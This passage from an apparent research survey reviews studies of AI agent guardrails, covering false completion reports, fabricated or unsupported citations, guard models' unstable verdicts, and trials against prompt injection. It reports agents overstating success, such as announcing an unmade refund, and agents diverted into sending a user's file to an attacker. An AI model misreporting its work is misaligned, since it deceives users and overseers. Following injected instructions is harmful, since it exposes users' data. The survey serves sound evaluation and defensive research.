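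Most of these results come from one model, and a larger model from the same family labelled the answers. One person checked a sample of 30 labels. The reliability of such judges depends on what they are asked to label. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judges agreed only moderately on how an agent had behaved (a kappa of 0.58), but closely on whether its answer matched the known truth (0.91).

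### False reports of completion

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as one that claims or strongly implies success when the trace does not support it. An agent that fails and says so has reported faithfully. The definition applies whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcomes of 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. In one example, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Advani labeled the failed runs by searching their closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and the labels agreed with a human's in 91.5% of 200 cases. The search found 616 false reports of success, 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs.

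False reports made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail, but 3% in telecom. In telecom tasks, the simulated user can also check the state of the system, which might discourage false claims or expose them before the task ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the user could do this. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

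He also looked at AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure covers only two agent designs, because two others always wrote "success" when they finished.

Language models that judged the τ²-bench runs were poor at spotting false reports of success. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false report of success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best of five judges scored 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs in the closing messages scored 0.83 on new tasks.

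Two of the paper's other comparisons are weaker than they look. The first is that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. The share of false successes in a sample follows from the published figures:

```
share of false successes = share flagged × precision / recall

classifier:  10% × 50% / 72% ≈  7%
judge:       10% × 58% / 13% ≈ 45%
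```

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of false successes caught. The two samples evidently had very different shares of false successes. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is. AUROC does not have this limit, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is still evidence against the judges.

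The second is the classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, which measures how well it separates false claims of success from admitted failures. A guardrail has to separate false claims of success from true ones, since it could identify admitted failures by reading the status that the agent wrote.

Also, the classifier learns which wording tends to accompany failure but checks nothing against the database. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or vice versa.

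Comparing individual claims with the trace looks more promising. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were faulty after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction to create them. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

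Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the claims in a report and compare each with the trace. On 419 of the reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. One author labelled the reports and a second verified the labels, so there were no two independent sets of labels to compare. The detector's instructions also came from the team's own classification of errors, which may have helped it match their judgement. Advani used older models and asked a different question, so the two papers don't show how much of the improvement comes from checking claim by claim.

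*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic measures false completion claims in its recent Claude models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding.

### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence that cites it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. A guardrail can catch most of these by trying the link or looking for it in the trace, but checking whether a page supports the sentence is harder.

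In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. They split each answer into statements, then built one table of the sources each statement cites and another of the sources that support it.

Suppose the Milan agent lists two pages as sources. It makes three statements and cites the first page for each: the deadline is 30 days, the advice is free, and the office has a Farsi interpreter. Both pages support the first two statements, and neither supports the third. The main measures are then:

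```
unsupported statements = 1 of 3 statements                   ≈ 33%
citation accuracy      = 2 correct citations / 3 made        ≈ 67%
citation thoroughness  = 2 correct citations / 4 possible    = 50%
```

The table gives results for the five research agents, in percent.

| Research agent | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini | 53.6 | 50.3 |
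| YouChat | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity | 97.5 | 58.0 |

These figures call for caution. A language model judged whether sources supported the statements, and its judgments correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 cases. The audit also excluded about 15% of the web addresses because it could not read the pages. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile, because if almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its correct citations must belong to statements the audit classed as irrelevant.

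Later audits found the same gap between finding a page and representing it correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but they scored lower on factual accuracy than on working links or relevance, and their accuracy fell as they searched more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations of real biomedical papers. Its main judge found that the cited paper did not support the claim in 13% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20% of Qwen3.6's and 57% of GLM-5.1's, although the GLM sample had only 97 citations. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the full text.

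A checker's results can depend on how much of the source it reads. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that cutting passages to a fixed length makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. The test cases matter too. A threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of harder ones that people had labelled. The Farsi claim is probably one of the harder mismatches.

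When several agents write a report together, the error may start well before the final draft. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes through three open-source research systems. An agent may invent a claim, rely on uncited earlier text, drop the citations from its own output, or cite only some of the sources it used. If one agent summarises the legal aid page without a citation, the agent that writes the answer can't tell whether "Farsi" came from the page.

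### Finding the step that went wrong

To correct a report, a guardrail often has to find the step that introduced the error. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHallu* on 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. Ten graduate students labelled the runs with help from language models. For each wrong answer, they identified the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. They initially agreed on the step in 78% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

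The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the faulty step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to find. Five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on these errors, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. The paper's abstract presents the 11.6% average as if it were the best model's score. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool errors are difficult because the checker has to track the system's state.

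Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as much text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. TraceSafe-Bench found no such decline, perhaps because it cuts off each trace at the fault, while a checker on AgentHallu has to search the whole run.

Liu and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately difficult by removing every run on which four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed. The scores therefore probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary runs. For the same reason, the 443 wrong answers don't indicate how often agents hallucinate.

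In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined single decisions instead. They froze runs just before a point where agents tend to go wrong and asked each model for the next action. An action counted as hallucinated if it conflicted with the instructions, the history of the run or what the agent could currently see. In one case, an agent tried to switch from a chat with Mike to one with Mark. The switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent sent Mark's password there.

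Models of that time hallucinated in 26% to 44% of cases. A DeepSeek model that could not complete the whole test had the lowest rate. Impossible goals caused far more trouble than pop-up windows, which most models ignored. Because Zhang and colleagues chose decisions that were likely to go wrong, the rates do not apply to ordinary steps. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with human labels in about 76% of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

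### Accurate records of bad data and bad decisions

A guardrail can only compare an agent's report with the log, and some actions never reach the log. Even a complete log can contain false data, such as an outdated deadline from the legal aid page. A signed receipt proves only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

Tools can also return stale or incomplete data without reporting an error. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that developers seldom rerun a tool call independently to check its result. Rerunning a call would reveal a temporary fault, but the legal aid page would still show the outdated deadline, and repeating the email call would send the user's file twice.

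An accurate report also doesn't mean that the agent acted wisely. If the agent emails the user's file to an attacker's address and truthfully reports that it used the address on the page, the report passes all four steps of the check.

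## Paired experiments on guard models with and without retrieved text

The pages a guardrail reads to check a deadline or an address can correct its verdict, but irrelevant pages can also change it. Testers can't distinguish these effects if the guardrail judges each case only once.

In a paired experiment, a guard model judges the same case twice with one thing changed. It might judge the answer "you have 30 days to appeal" alongside the Milan user's question, then judge it again with an encyclopedia article about Milan's railway station added to the input. If the verdict changes, the article is the likely cause. The change could also be due to chance, since some guard models give different verdicts on identical input, as FlowJudge did with tool calls. A careful experiment therefore also measures how often verdicts change when nothing of substance in the input has changed.

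### Harmless passages from Wikipedia

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guard models with and without retrieved text: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as guards. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with retrieved documents in its input.

They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, a search program found the five passages of English Wikipedia that best matched its wording. Each guard model then did two jobs:

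```
input check:    judge(query)           and  judge(query + passages)
output check:   judge(query, answer)   and  judge(query + passages, answer)

flip rate = cases in which the verdict changed / all cases
```

For the output check, eight language models wrote a total of 54,179 answers, always with access to the retrieved passages. Both tests in a pair therefore used the same answer, and the only difference was whether the guard received the passages along with the query.

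The flip rate is easy to compute because it needs no labels, but it counts corrections as well as new errors. For the input check, every query is harmful, so any flip from "unsafe" to "safe" is a new error. For the output check, She and colleagues labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand.

| Check | Flip rate, lowest to highest guard | Average flip rate | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
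| Input | 3% to 24% | 10.9% | 72% |
| Output | 5% to 15% | 8.4% | 64% of the hand-labelled sample |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on the input check. In numbers of queries, its result looks like this:

```
verdicts changed                   24% of 6,795     ≈ 1,630
  right to wrong (now "safe")      90% of 1,630     ≈ 1,470
  wrong to right (now "unsafe")    10% of 1,630     ≈   160
extra harmful queries let through  1,470 − 160      ≈ 1,310
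rise in miss rate                  1,310 / 6,795    ≈ 19 points
```

The miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 points across the five guards. Llama Guard 4 accounts for more than half of that increase, and the miss rates of the other four rose by about 4 points on average.

A guard's steadiness on queries when retrieved passages were added was a poor guide to its steadiness on answers. Of the five guards, gpt-oss-20b was the second steadiest on queries and the least steady on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on answers, but in the hand-labelled sample of answers to harmful queries, 80% of its changes were from right to wrong. The share for Llama Guard 3 was only 33%, so the passages mostly corrected its mistakes. With 30 labelled cases per guard, these shares are rough.

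She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from over-refusal test sets. The input checks changed about 14% of their verdicts, and only a third of those changes were errors. Encyclopedia passages apparently push an input guard towards "safe" whatever the query, so it raises fewer false alarms on harmless queries but misses more harmful ones. They suggest that guards associate informative text with safety, or default to "safe" when the input gets complicated, but they tested neither explanation. Output checks showed no such clear tendency, since nearly half of the 200 changes that the team labelled across both kinds of query went from "safe" to "unsafe".

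### Number, relevance and choice of passages

One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. On the output check, gpt-oss-20b's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by 1.5 points or less. On the input check, extra passages made little difference to three of the five guards.

The number of retrieved passages affected Llama Guard 4's accuracy more than its flip rate shows. With one passage, 55% of its changed verdicts on queries were errors, so errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, 95% of the changed verdicts were errors.

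Random passages from the same encyclopedia also changed verdicts. On the output check, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages than with relevant ones for four of the five guards. On the input check, it was lower for three guards and higher for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Retrieving passages with Contriever, which matches them by meaning instead of shared words, lowered the flip rate for all five guards on the input check and for four on the output check, but many verdicts still changed.

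These results don't show how much of the effect, if any, comes from the passages, because She and colleagues also put the longer query in a template. The template tells the reader to answer from its own knowledge and the documents, then lists the passages, then gives the question. The guard sees all of this as the user's message. Their condition with zero passages is the plain query without the template, so it can't separate the effect of the passages from that of the template. The effect appears almost in full with a single passage and persists when the passage is random, as one would expect if the template mattered.

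Rewording alone can also change verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guard models on paraphrases and found that the larger version of Llama Guard 3 had a flip rate of 50% on texts it had confidently rated unsafe, compared with 0.25% on texts it had confidently rated safe. Guard models may therefore be least stable on harmful queries, whatever the change. She and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely output, which should limit random variation, but they did not subtract the flip rate that trivial edits would produce. Their results are good evidence that verdicts depend on the surrounding text, but weaker evidence that documents disrupt verdicts more than other changes do.

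### Two weak remedies

She and her colleagues first let the gpt-oss models reason for longer. The smaller model reached its output limit before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. The larger one improved by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on answers.

They also rewrote the guards' instructions to say that the user's message may contain retrieved passages, which the guard should ignore. This again lowered the flip rate modestly, for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on answers. On queries, though, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors for four of the five guards.

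It is simpler to run a plain content check on the query before the harness adds any documents. This isn't possible for a gateway that sees only the assembled input, and it doesn't help a guard that needs the documents to judge a fact.

### Retrieval and the answering model

Retrieved text can also change the behavior of the model that writes the answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, which predates the work on guards, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight of the eleven behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. GPT-4o also got worse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed very low.

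Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the rise. An and colleagues classified 94.7% of the retrieved sets as safe, and Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer to 7.9% of questions with a safe set and 31.5% of those with an unsafe one:

```
with safe sets      94.7% × 7.9%    ≈ 7.5%
with unsafe sets     5.3% × 31.5%   ≈ 1.7%
all questions                       ≈ 9.2%
```

About four in five of the model's unsafe answers followed safe paragraphs. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Other times it added information from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

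In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this finding under tighter control. They wrote harmful questions whose answers they had located in particular Wikipedia articles, then gave five newer open models either no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as with no documents or less often, Phi-4 slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5 clearly more often. All five models were safer with random documents than with none, partly because they replied that the documents didn't contain the information.

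So a harmless document can make an answering model less safe, but probably for fewer models than An and colleagues' results suggest. The way they identified safe sets of documents may explain part of the difference. They marked a document as unsafe only if two language models agreed that it was, so some documents with harmful answers may have counted as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, by contrast, knew which article held the answer.

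Both teams also used guard models to score the answers. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, one of the guards whose verdicts later proved sensitive to added text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser took a majority vote of three guards, whose pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. WildGuard flagged 23% of the answers to questions about financial crimes, while ShieldGemma flagged 0.8%. The broad comparisons between conditions held whichever guard scored the answers, but the verdict on a given answer often depended on the guard.

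### Newer guards and the language of the request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, applied the paired design to newer guards and to tool calls. They took 1,220 labelled steps from TS-Bench and translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, rather than adding documents. The history, the proposed call and the label stayed byte-for-byte identical, so the correct verdict could not have changed.

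They also measured the noise that She et al. did not remove. One control changed only the spacing of the request, and six others reworded it in English. Each guard that ran as a managed service judged every case three times. They then subtracted each guard's flip rate under the spacing change from its flip rate under translation.

Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, this adjusted flip rate rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording in English moved no general-purpose guard by more than 1.4 points. The table gives the changes in error rates for selected guards, in percentage points. The smallest changes may be noise.

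| Guard | Miss rate, French | Miss rate, Amharic | False alarm rate, French | False alarm rate, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | +4.5 | +7.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +0.6 | −1.7 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −2.3 | −1.7 | −5.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guards trained specifically to judge agents were the most sensitive to the language of the request. ShieldAgent changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, although its false alarm rate fell. The changes were also concentrated in certain requests, which the averages don't show. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

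Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the extra changes tended to occur at steps where the agent's recorded reasoning repeated the request in English. The guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between a Turkish request and English reasoning, but this explanation is untested because it comes from an analysis done after the results were known. Such an effect would matter in Milan, where a user writes in Farsi and the agent may well reason in English, but Farsi was not one of the five languages.

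Gemini 3.8 Flash has a flip rate of zero in the table because its verdicts did not depend on the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request altogether, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 paired comparisons. It was also the most accurate guard in the study, so the attacks in this benchmark must be recognisable without the request. But a guard that ignores the request could not tell whether the Milan user asked for an email, since only the request shows this, and its flip rate would still be zero.

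A low flip rate is good only if the verdict should stay the same. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes training pairs in which the request, the tool call and the delivery are identical and only the policy changes. The same email to the legal aid office could comply with a policy that permits such referrals and violate one that doesn't. A guard that gave the same verdict under both policies would be wrong in one of the two cases.

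### One policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's humanitarian study varied the language of the policy. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Three guardrails (FlowJudge, GLIDER and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano acting as a judge) then judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same content.

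FlowJudge and GLIDER score on five-point scales, and the study counted a disagreement when the scores under the two policies differed by at least two points. GPT-5 nano gives only a pass or a fail, so any change counted. The table shows disagreements out of 60 answers from each model.

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small | All 180 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
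| GLIDER | 22 | 24 | 32 | 43% |
| GPT-5 nano (average of three runs) | 6 | 8 | 13 | 15% |

FlowJudge looks consistent, but *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* attributes this partly to leniency. FlowJudge's average scores were all above 4 out of 5, so a two-point drop was rare under either policy. It was most lenient on answers in Farsi, and its scores for Mistral Small's Farsi answers averaged more than a point higher than those of the study's human annotator, who is fluent in Farsi and has worked on refugee issues.

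GLIDER was stricter than the annotator throughout. GPT-5 nano failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 of those 30 under the Farsi policy. The annotator failed none of them, but she passed any answer with up to three violations.

FlowJudge and GLIDER ran only once, so an unknown part of GLIDER's 43% may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a charity that translated its policy for its own staff would probably expect the same verdicts from both versions.

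### Invented reasons and unsupported verdicts

Some of the explanations the guardrails gave for their verdicts included details that were not in the text being judged. GLIDER marked down one answer for misusing several religious and personal terms, none of which appeared in it. FlowJudge called another answer dangerous for discouraging medical help, although the answer had not done so. One guardrail described a user as Syrian although the question gave no nationality. Invented details like these were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

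As a judge, GPT-5 nano sometimes confused the user's question with the answer it was judging. In one example from the study, a user asked about a Croatian rule on unlocking phones for the authorities and mentioned a plan to buy a new phone and open new accounts. GPT-5 nano failed the reply partly for describing burner phones and new accounts. Retrieved documents would add a third kind of text that a judge could confuse with the answer.

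None of the guardrails could search, yet they often confidently affirmed or rejected laws, contact details and names. The approval of a reply about the Milan deadline was one example. The study's accuracy policy also required answers to acknowledge that procedures vary by region or may have changed. A guardrail can check for that acknowledgement without searching, and an answer that included it would have warned the Milan user not to rely on a single number.

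Some of the policy's other risks are also specific to the setting. Advising a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy but could expose them to arrest. A guard would need background on the user's situation to detect this risk, so removing all context from its input would not solve the problem either.

### Judges that search for themselves

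At a conference in June 2026, Pakzad and her colleagues had 35 participants choose scenarios and policies, then compare how a judge with tools such as web search and one without them assessed the same answers. According to *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, the two versions agreed on 90% of verdicts. Search changed the judge's evidence more often than its verdict.

Judges that could search did not always do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in every run and averaged 4.1 tool calls per run. GPT-5 nano averaged 0.2, so at least 80% of its runs involved no tool calls. In those runs, neither version of the judge searched, so agreement was to be expected. If GPT-5 nano had done half the runs and all of its runs without tool calls had ended in agreement, verdicts would have differed in about 17% of the remaining runs, compared with 10% overall. The article does not give GPT-5 nano's actual share of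 the runs.

Search raised some verdicts and lowered others. It confirmed the facts in one reply about asylum, which raised the reply's score. In another case, it exposed a factual error that the judge without search had missed, and the verdict dropped from "pass" to "borderline".

Those two examples sound like improvements, but the 90% figure is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Take 100 answers, each simply right or wrong, on which the two versions of a judge agree 90 times:

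| What happens on the 90 shared verdicts and the 10 others | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| 85 shared verdicts are right, and search is right on all 10 others | 85 | 95 |
| 85 shared verdicts are right, and search is wrong on all 10 others | 95 | 85 |
| 50 shared verdicts are right, and search is right on all 10 others | 50 | 60 |

Only labels that come from somewhere other than the judges can tell these rows apart, and the article reports none for the session.

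Judges with and without search could make the same error. A judge without search may have learned Italy's old 7-day limit for border cases in training, and a judge with search may find the same limit on an outdated page. Both would then accept the wrong deadline, and the judge with search would have a link to support it. Its explanation might still be more useful, because a person can open the link and see the date.

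### Comparisons against known answers

Tests of automated fact-checkers give some evidence of what retrieval adds. In Min and colleagues' test, giving ChatGPT Wikipedia passages brought the share of claims it accepted much closer to the share human annotators accepted. But the researchers chose the source, and a fixed program did the searching. A judge that decides for itself whether to search, what to search for and when to stop can get any of those decisions wrong.

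*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compares judges on 24 situations with known answers, in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful because something has changed. For example, logging a problem and waiting for the on-call engineer is usually sensible, but it is wrong if somebody needs to stop the process at once. A language model given the proposed action and the current state of the system caught all 24 harmful choices and raised no false alarms on the 24 correct ones. Guardrails given only the action, including Llama Guard 4 and the same language model under a fixed policy, missed harmful choices of this kind.

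The paper treats this perfect score as an upper bound, since the judge received the same cues about the state that the agent had. The judge also didn't have to search for these cues and had no reason to doubt them. For the Milan deadline, this would mean giving the judge the user's procedure, the date of their application and the current law. The result supports giving a guard the facts it needs, but it doesn't show that a guard can find them.

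Direct evidence may be published soon. In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) mentions that the machine learning conference NeurIPS has accepted her work on whether tools make guardrails more reliable.

In any such test, judges with search could differ because of which sites they can open, even if they reason equally well. In an example from the same post, Pakzad asked three agents to update a World Bank database on public procurement. Claude could not load the live country profiles and used another World Bank source with data from 2018, while the portal showed a profile from 2022. The other two agents started from the newer data.

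### Keeping the evidence apart from the item judged

Experiments start from different assumptions depending on whether they treat added text as a disturbance or as information. She et al. chose general safety judgements, which a harmless encyclopedia passage should not change. But when a guard checks the claim "you have 7 days", a passage from the new decree should determine its verdict. The same page may contain both the sentence that settles the deadline and several paragraphs irrelevant to whether the agent should email a case number.

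Developers have tried marking the boundary between the two kinds of text. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of open-source guard models whose training data wrap external text in explicit tags, so that instructions hidden in that text are less likely to steer the guard's analysis. The developers report F1 scores above 94%, but Help Net Security gives no comparison with a version trained without tags, so it is unclear how much the tags contribute. Training a model to respect a boundary is still a stronger measure than telling it to in a prompt, which barely helped in She and colleagues' test.

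A more reliable separation is to withhold text that a check doesn't need. The Milan agent's guardrail could split its work like this:

1. A check on the email sees the user's request, the proposed call and the charity's policy, but not the page.
2. A fact check sees one claim, such as the deadline, and the passages that bear on it.
3. The fact check returns a short result in fixed fields: supported, contradicted or undecided, with the source and its date.
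4. A rule combines the results.

The page could then no longer influence the check on the email merely by being in its input. CaMeL similarly keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what each check needs, and the embassy example shows how easily a relevant fact could be left out.

The fact check in the second step still has to read untrusted pages, and if it runs its own searches, it is an agent that an attacker can target with hidden instructions. Fixed fields limit the damage because they have no place for an instruction to approve the email, but a false address can still get through in the address field.

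## Trials with a guardrail acting on a running agent

In a live trial, researchers run the same tasks with and without the guardrail, so they can measure harm, task success, delay and cost together. They can also see what the Milan agent does after the guardrail blocks its email, which recorded runs can't show.

### Two scores in AgentDojo

Several trials use AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent works with data that an attacker may have tampered with. Its tasks cover office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

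After each run, short programs inspect the state of the simulated environment, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or moved money. No language model grades the result. The two scores are:

```
task success    = runs in which the agent completed the user's task / all runs
attack success  = runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted
                  / runs with an attack
```

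AgentDojo scores completing the user's task and resisting attacks separately because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, the Milan agent could give the user the right deadline but also send their file to an attacker.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, a low attack success rate may reflect a weak agent instead of a good defence.

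Few trials measure task success both with and without an attack. Task success under attack shows whether the guardrail lets the agent complete the user's task despite the attack, while task success without one shows how much the guardrail interferes in normal use.

Some instructions in retrieved text are harmless. If the legal aid page tells visitors to bring their decision letter, the agent should pass that on. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which third-party instructions can be helpful. A guardrail that treats every instruction in a tool result as an attack would make the agent fail some AgentDyn tasks.

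### Three responses to the Milan email

Suppose a guardrail flags the email with the user's name, phone number and case number. It can respond in three ways:

1. **Stop the run.** The email doesn't go out, but the user never hears about the deadline or the interpreter either.
2. **Refuse the call.** The harness tells the agent that it can't send the email, and the run continues. The agent may answer the question or try the same thing again.
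3. **Return feedback.** The guardrail explains that the user asked where to find legal aid and did not ask the agent to share their file. The agent can then give the user the office's address and offer to draft an email.

Whether a guardrail stops the run or gives the agent feedback matters most when the guardrail is wrong. In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) tested eight defences on four small open models. One, a guard model that judged whether a call fitted the request, wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack. They scored its judgements but did not let it act on them. If it had stopped the run at every flag, and its errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 12%, it would have ended about 47% of harmless five-call runs early (1 − 0.88⁵). If it had given feedback instead, a false alarm might have added only one turn.

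### Stopping compared with feedback

Mou and colleagues used their own guard model, TS-Guard, to compare stopping an agent with giving it feedback. In one arm, they put TS-Guard into LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system from Meta that stops the run when it detects a problem. In the other arm, called TS-Flow, they added TS-Guard's analysis and verdict to the agent's input before the tool call ran, and the agent reconsidered.

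The table gives results on AgentDojo and on the indirect prompt injection part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated tasks. Each cell shows attack success, then task success, in percent.

| Agent and benchmark | No guardrail | Stop the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6 / 42.6 | 1.1 / 36.5 | 1.8 / 42.7 |
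| GPT-4o, ASB | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 86.5 / 52.3 | 6.5 / 50.0 | 7.0 / 58.1 |

Giving agents feedback prevented nearly as many attacks as stopping them, and the agents that received feedback completed more tasks. The stopping arm also included LlamaFirewall's input filter, so the two arms differed in more than just feedback versus stopping.

A guardrail raised GPT-4o's task success by 16 points, probably because Mou and colleagues measured task success under attack, when an unguarded agent often abandons the user's task for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, attackers diverted Qwen2.5-14B much less often, and feedback raised its task success by only 0.1 points. These figures don't measure how feedback affects runs without an attack.

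The paper's abstract reports 65% fewer harmful tool calls and about 10% more completed tasks. The 65% figure matches the average drop in attack success in percentage points, across two agents and three types of test. Task success rose by an average of about 7 points across the same six comparisons.

The content of the feedback also mattered. When Qwen2.5-14B received only a safety rating, attacks on ASB succeeded 26.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Task success was 52.5% with the rating alone, almost the same as without a guardrail. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes do not take the feedback into account. In the Milan case, an agent told only "unsafe" might not know whether the problem was the recipient, the case number or the email itself.

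If the user's own request is harmful, stopping the run interrupts no legitimate task. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of such requests, GPT-4o refused 96.6% when the guardrail stopped the run and 94.3% when it gave feedback instead.

TS-Guard's training data included runs from ASB, so the AgentDojo results are better evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Proceed, refuse or revise

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* first shows that a guard model can detect an attack without preventing it, a problem that tests on recorded runs miss. On ASB, existing guard models detected an average of 58.6% of prompt injection attacks. When the team passed the models' warnings to the agent, fewer than 38% of the detected attacks failed, and the agent completed the user's task in fewer than 3% of cases.

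The team's system, TRIAD, therefore chooses between "proceed", "refuse" and "update". If it chooses "update", the agent revises its plan using the feedback. After three failed attempts, the run ends without the call. "Update" would be the right decision for the Milan email, because the user's question is harmless and only the email is a problem.

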